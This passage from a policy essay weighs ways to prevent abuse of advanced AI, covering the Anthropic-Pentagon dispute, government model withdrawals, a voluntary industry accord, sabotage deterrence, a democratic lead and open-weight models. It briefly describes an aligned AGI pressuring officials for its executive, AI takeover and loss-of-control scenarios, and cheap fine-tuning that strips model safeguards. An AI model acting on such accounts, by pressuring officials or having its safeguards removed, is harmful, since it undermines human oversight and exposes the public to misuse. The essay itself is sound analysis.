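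Timing also matters for political reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who might gain that power, those people will work harder to keep it.

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, by the political economist Andy Hall, quotes a 2017 email in which OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against setting up the company in a way that would let him become a dictator. Nine years later, Brockman and Musk both ran frontier AI companies, and neither company had a structure that outsiders could rely on to stop them from abusing the technology.

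Even a well-meaning company could abuse its AI. *Alignment is not enough* describes an executive with an aligned AGI who asks it to cure a hundred diseases. Health ministries are slow to use the cures, so he has the AGI pressure some officials. He then gets his candidate elected to reduce inequality, which is making people ill. By the end he has remade much of the world without ever meaning harm.

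### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and the two later disagreed about how the military could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026).

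On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) reports that neither cited any legal authority. The formal letters followed on 3 March. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

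Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. A judge in California blocked the wider ban on government use. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). In August, the California court ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public comments about safe uses of Claude (Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

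The Washington court reached the opposite result under the other law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. His main reason, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), was that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in building Claude further into its systems. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

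The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) presents the case as one about reliability, in which the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The danger is real. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Musk said that SpaceX would begin to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry its astronauts. He took it back within hours. If the army could not fight without one company's AI, that company would have a great deal of influence over the government.

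Anthropic's case is also reasonable. The law was written when people had to read messages one at a time, and it may permit surveillance that was impractical before AI. If so, "any lawful purpose" protects citizens less than it seems to. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract and bought from another company. Instead it used a power meant for suppliers who might sabotage its systems, which also affected Anthropic's business with other companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges.

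Each side's strongest argument is a criticism of the other. A company did restrain the world's most powerful military for a while with only a contract. But the company chose the limits itself, could drop them after a change of management, and can't stop a competitor from accepting the work. Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, although Altman said that it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

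The dispute would have been more dangerous if Anthropic had possessed a superintelligence. *Alignment is not enough* points out that a company could probably keep such a system from the US government only by using or threatening force. A company that could do that would no longer be a check on the state.

### Models off the market

The government also found a faster way to pressure a company. An executive order in June 2026 proposed that developers voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open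 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that in practice the United States now licenses AI models.

There is a good case for such a power. If a model on sale turns out to help people attack hospitals or power grids, the government can't wait for Congress to pass a law. A company's voluntary promises are a poor substitute, because the company loses money every day its model is unavailable.

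But a licence normally comes with published criteria, written reasons and an appeal. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, and the company had been in court against the same government since March, so the question is hard to avoid. Even an honest official would benefit from a rule that an emergency withdrawal lapses after, say, 14 days unless a judge has seen the evidence and renews it.

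A president who wanted to capture the industry could use an informal licence to reward loyal companies, and a company close to the president could use it to keep competitors' models off the market. Licensing gives power over companies to whoever has influence over the licensing officials, not just to the state, so the second possibility is easy to overlook. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation, started in 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million from investors and executives, including Brockman.

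### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to test them and a committee of directors to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

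The argument for the accord is that companies understand their models better than officials do, and that rules written today could be obsolete in a year. Six rivals also accepted the same commitments at once, so none of them puts itself at a disadvantage by keeping them. Critics objected to the accord's vague language, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

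On 3 December, the signatories agreed to form a safety team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Each AI company will hire the firm that judges it. Enron, an American energy company, also hired its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Lawmakers could adopt the same rules for AI, with a similar board that also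 chooses each company's auditor.

Better auditors still wouldn't be looking for abuse by the people who operate the models. The controls are supposed to monitor the models' alignment and make sure they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is sensible while engineers can't fully control AI. But a model that compiled a list of the president's critics for an intelligence agency would pass, because it would be doing just what its operator expected. The government task force that oversees the accord is unlikely to object either, since its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence.

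## Could deterrence, a lead for democracies or wide access replace an agreement?

Courts, auditors and whistleblowers at home can't protect a country from a foreign power with better AI, and the international agreements that might are a long way off. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents. Some people therefore want a substitute for an agreement. Some would threaten to wreck any AI project that would let its owner dominate everyone else. Others want democracies to get so far ahead that no dictatorship can catch up, and still others want everyone to have the technology so that nobody has a monopoly.

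### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage would deter rivals from trying to build superintelligence. A government that saw a rival about to build it would fear that the rival might lose control of the system, which might kill everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to everyone else. The government would therefore sabotage the project, and because the rival expects this, it doesn't try to build the system. The paper calls this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

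The attraction of MAIM is that nobody has to trust anybody. It also doesn't depend on AI being uncontrollable, because the fear of domination would be enough. The threat would work roughly like this:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building, for instance by breaking into its engineers' phones and work chat.
2. They report a bid for dominance. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help, which might fit ten years of progress into one.
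3. The government sabotages the project secretly. An insider corrupts the training data, or hackers make the chips fail more often, and the finished model turns out to be disappointing.
4. If the project continues, hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it.
5. Missiles hit the data centre.
6. As a last resort, the government attacks or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

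Hendrycks and colleagues accept that governments would have to maintain this stand-off deliberately. Each side needs to see what the other is building, or it might bomb an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. Each also has to believe that the other would act, and any fighting has to stay limited to the AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to explain in advance which provocations would lead to which attacks, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspections. They also want governments to agree not to put data centres in bunkers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

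The first problem is knowing when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances gradually. If AI does 80% of a company's research in March and 85% in April, Chinese officials can't easily say which month justified an attack. A reply posted under their article says that fully automated research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. David Abecassis, one of the people behind the proposed halt led by the United States and China, answers in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the process might be much faster, and that a government that waited for full automation would be reacting at the last possible moment. He also finds the plan for inspections circular, because governments are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage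 but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may also just delay a project. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, against Iran's nuclear programme, but Abecassis says it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the two sides sabotaged each other's AI and kept going, but more slowly. An attack can also make the victim more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret weapons programme.

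If two rivals slow each other down, the one in the lead could benefit. Suppose one country needs 24 more months to build superintelligence and its rival needs 30. If each loses a quarter of its working time to sabotage, they finish after 32 and 40 months, and the lead grows from six months to eight.

A missile strike could do more damage, but the threat of one is hard to believe. If a government sees a 50% chance of domination should its rival's project go ahead, and losing the race counts as a loss of 20, as in the earlier illustration, its expected loss from waiting is 10. A strike with a 60% chance of stopping the project cuts that expected loss by 6, to 4. With nuclear war counted as a loss of 1,000, an invented figure and perhaps too low, the strike makes sense only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 0.6%. Even open hacking could be too risky, because the American nuclear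 policy of 2018, as Wildeford and Delaney read it, allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, also finds that war over AGI is unlikely. According to a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack would be most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to last. This is a problem for MAIM, because only leaders who believe in superintelligence would threaten to attack a data centre, and those leaders might really start a war.

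Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience would make war less likely, but it would also protect a government that really was trying to dominate the world. Mazarr is less worried about that because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could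 take over. That is plausible, but if he is wrong, his plan would do little to stop a takeover.

Solving alignment and control would make sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and spies, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Reliable AI guards that watched every engineer and every line of code could make projects that resistant. The attacker would also lose its best excuse, that it was saving everyone from a runaway AI, because bombing a controllable AI would only stop a rival from getting stronger.

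Even MAIM's supporters don't offer it as a complete replacement for an agreement. They want shared red lines, inspections and a promise not to build bunkers, and they don't expect the stand-off to last for decades. Deterrence seems more useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement. Inspectors would then have a defined limit to check, and a country accused of breaking it would know what to stop doing.

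### A lead for the democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for winning the race in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that somebody will build superintelligence first, and that a dictatorship that did so could make its rule permanent. He expected AI that does AI research to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. He also thought a "healthy lead" would give the United States time to slow down for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, and that it could then bring other countries into a safety regime on its own terms. That October, Amodei similarly proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing.

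American officials have since said more about winning than about what comes afterwards. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Some historical evidence supports trusting a democracy with a monopoly. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed doing so. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. A country with superintelligence might not face any comparable obstacle.

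Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a race has three dangers. The United States could lose it, it could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of superintelligence. They think loss of control could be much the worst. If engineers have already solved control, that danger disappears, but so does one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a lead, which is to have extra time to make the system safe. The case for a lead then depends entirely on who should have the power.

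A lead is easy to lose, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting AI companies from the best foreign spies could take years and would mean removing many talented employees, since more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. But even a short lead could matter a lot once AI speeds up its own development. At the fastest rate cited by the UN's scientific panel, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, so a leader three months ahead would have AI that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. If the leader's progress became ten times faster, it would make 30 months' worth of progress in those three months, and its AI could complete tasks about 180 times as long.

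Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which a race could lead to war:

- Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war.
- A country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.
- A weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision.
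- A government that feared permanent inferiority might attack while it still could, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the best chips.

They also see reasons for doubt, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computer research. But an attack might instead come from the country that is ahead. The RAND study found an attack more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so a democracy that had won the race might bomb its rival's data centres to stay ahead.

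Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because its public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it. They worry that American talk of a race will provoke one. They may be right about China's current intentions, but those could change quickly if its leaders concluded that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Would superintelligence cancel out nuclear weapons?

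All these plans assume that superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI probably won't enable a state to do either.

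A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores all at once. Suppose there are 200 targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the chance for each target rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82%. That still leaves an 18% chance that at least one weapon survives, and one might be enough to destroy a city. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions, so it wouldn't know whether to believe its AI's estimate of success. The defender could also add decoys and decide where to move its launchers by flipping coins, which no AI could predict.

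A hacker might disable all the weapons at once, which would make the calculation above much too reassuring. Fearon proposes disconnecting the command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and using codes on paper. A missile shield would not be enough either, because a country can deliver bombs by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and smugglers who can bring tonnes of drugs into a country could probably bring in a small bomb.

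North Korea is Fearon's best example of how little a nuclear power's size matters. It has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Superintelligence could make a country much richer and its army much better without making it more willing to risk losing a city.

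Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues go further and suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that a first strike would work. Fearon's argument seems convincing for AI that is somewhat better than people, but much less so for superintelligence.

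If he is right, an agreement should be easier to keep. In the earlier illustration, undetected cheating was worth 10 once control was solved, and inspectors needed a 70% chance of catching a cheat. If nuclear weapons reduced that value to 5, a 40% chance would be enough. But governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller emphasises in the same volume. A president who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise his missiles may still attack.

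Nuclear weapons also protect only the nine countries that have them and, less reliably, their allies. American protection would not help Germany or Japan if the United States were trying to dominate them.

### What would bind the winner?

American voters, courts and journalists restrain presidents, and supporters of a democratic lead can argue that they would also restrain whoever controlled the AI. But these institutions weaken if obedient machines replace the officials who might refuse an order. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States. Foreigners would have even less protection, because they can't vote there. A Kenyan might reasonably prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance and still object to both.

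Relying on a lasting lead also means trusting every future government that inherits it. Aschenbrenner's plan to build an international regime after winning is meant to reduce the risk of misuse, but the winner would have little need to keep its promises. Those promises would be more believable if other countries got some physical control over the AI before it gave the leader a decisive advantage. The winner would then be part of a joint project, with partners who could stop it.

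A moderate lead can still help a democracy bargain, and a country that has fallen far behind may have nothing to offer others in return for their restraint. The danger comes from trying to make the lead permanent.

### Letting everyone have the model

One argument for wide access is that it guards against monopoly. If a company publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and neither the company nor a president can take it back. A newspaper could use it to search leaked documents, and an opposition party could use it to check the government's accounts. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, supporters also say that AI helps defenders more than attackers, and that controls on chips concentrate power and could enable a world government.

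Gomes argues that restricting these open-weight models can reduce safety. People who lose legal access may turn to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers or secret copies, and regulators then see less of what they do. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Export controls also didn't stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing R1, a strong open-weight model, in January 2025.

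Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards either. The 20-cent experiment that Gomes cites needed as few as ten harmful training examples, and it worked on both an open model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could adapt through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI could block customers who did this once it noticed them, while nobody can block someone running a downloaded copy.

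Misuse by individuals is the most serious objection to publishing every model. Fearon expects AI's greatest danger to be helping small groups get weapons of mass destruction. Deterrence works badly against such groups because some don't care about surviving and others can't be found. If a published model let anyone make a deadly, contagious virus, and only one person in 100 million wanted to release one, that would still be about 80 people worldwide. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore ban the release of models as skilled in virology as experts. Such misuse isn't one of the four abuses of power, but a remedy for those abuses isn't worth adopting if it causes a pandemic.

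Solving alignment would do little to make wide access safe, because a perfectly obedient model would also obey a terrorist. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders is one of the better protections against a coup, but wide access would undermine it if plotters could download a copy and retrain it.

Publishing weights also doesn't make people equally powerful. The UN panel's figures for computing power imply that if everyone ran the same model, Americans could run five copies for every one run in China, and more than seven for every one run in the rest of the world combined. A government has things its citizens can't download, such as tax records and an army. If a dissident used a free model to write leaflets, the police might use the same model to find her by reading everyone's messages.

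Companies also have better models than the public does. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is larger if we count models that companies haven't released. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company used its best model internally for six months before selling it. The best open-weight model would then be about nine months behind. At the rates of progress the UN panel cites, the company's model could handle tasks two to five times as long as the open-weight model could, and the difference would be much greater if AI research sped up.

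If that estimate is about right, open models are still close enough to act as a check on companies. A hospital that can switch to a free model doesn't have to accept whatever terms a supplier offers. But this depends on a few developers, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best models. They may stop when the models become valuable enough to keep private or when their government tells them to.

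Gomes would let people share model weights widely but have chips report or restrict dangerous uses, under an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's. That might keep many of the benefits of openness, but it would need the same inspectors and trusted hardware as a treaty. It would also give somebody the power to decide what everyone else's chips may do.

### Which abuses would each plan prevent?

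| | Seizure of power | Company capture | Oppression at home | Domination of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threats | Little help; could make it easier | Little effect | Probably worse | Some protection for great powers, at the risk of war |
| A democratic lead | Worse if the lead becomes a monopoly | Worse if a company holds the lead | Better than a dictatorship's lead, while democracy lasts | Stops one rival but may create another dominant state |
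| Wide access | Some help if opponents have enough chips | The most help | Helps both citizens and police | Some help, limited by unequal computing power |

Threats of sabotage could make domestic abuses worse because a country that expects saboteurs has a reason to hide its AI projects, put them under military guard and spy on its engineers. Judges and journalists would then find it harder to learn what a president was doing with the AI. Democracies racing for a lead face similar pressure to keep their projects secret.

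Wide access is the only one of these plans that gives ordinary people something they can use against their own government. Its benefits are greatest for models that are useful but can't help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. Governments could let developers publish those models and restrict the most powerful ones, but someone would have to test each model, and rival countries would have to agree on which ones were too dangerous to release.
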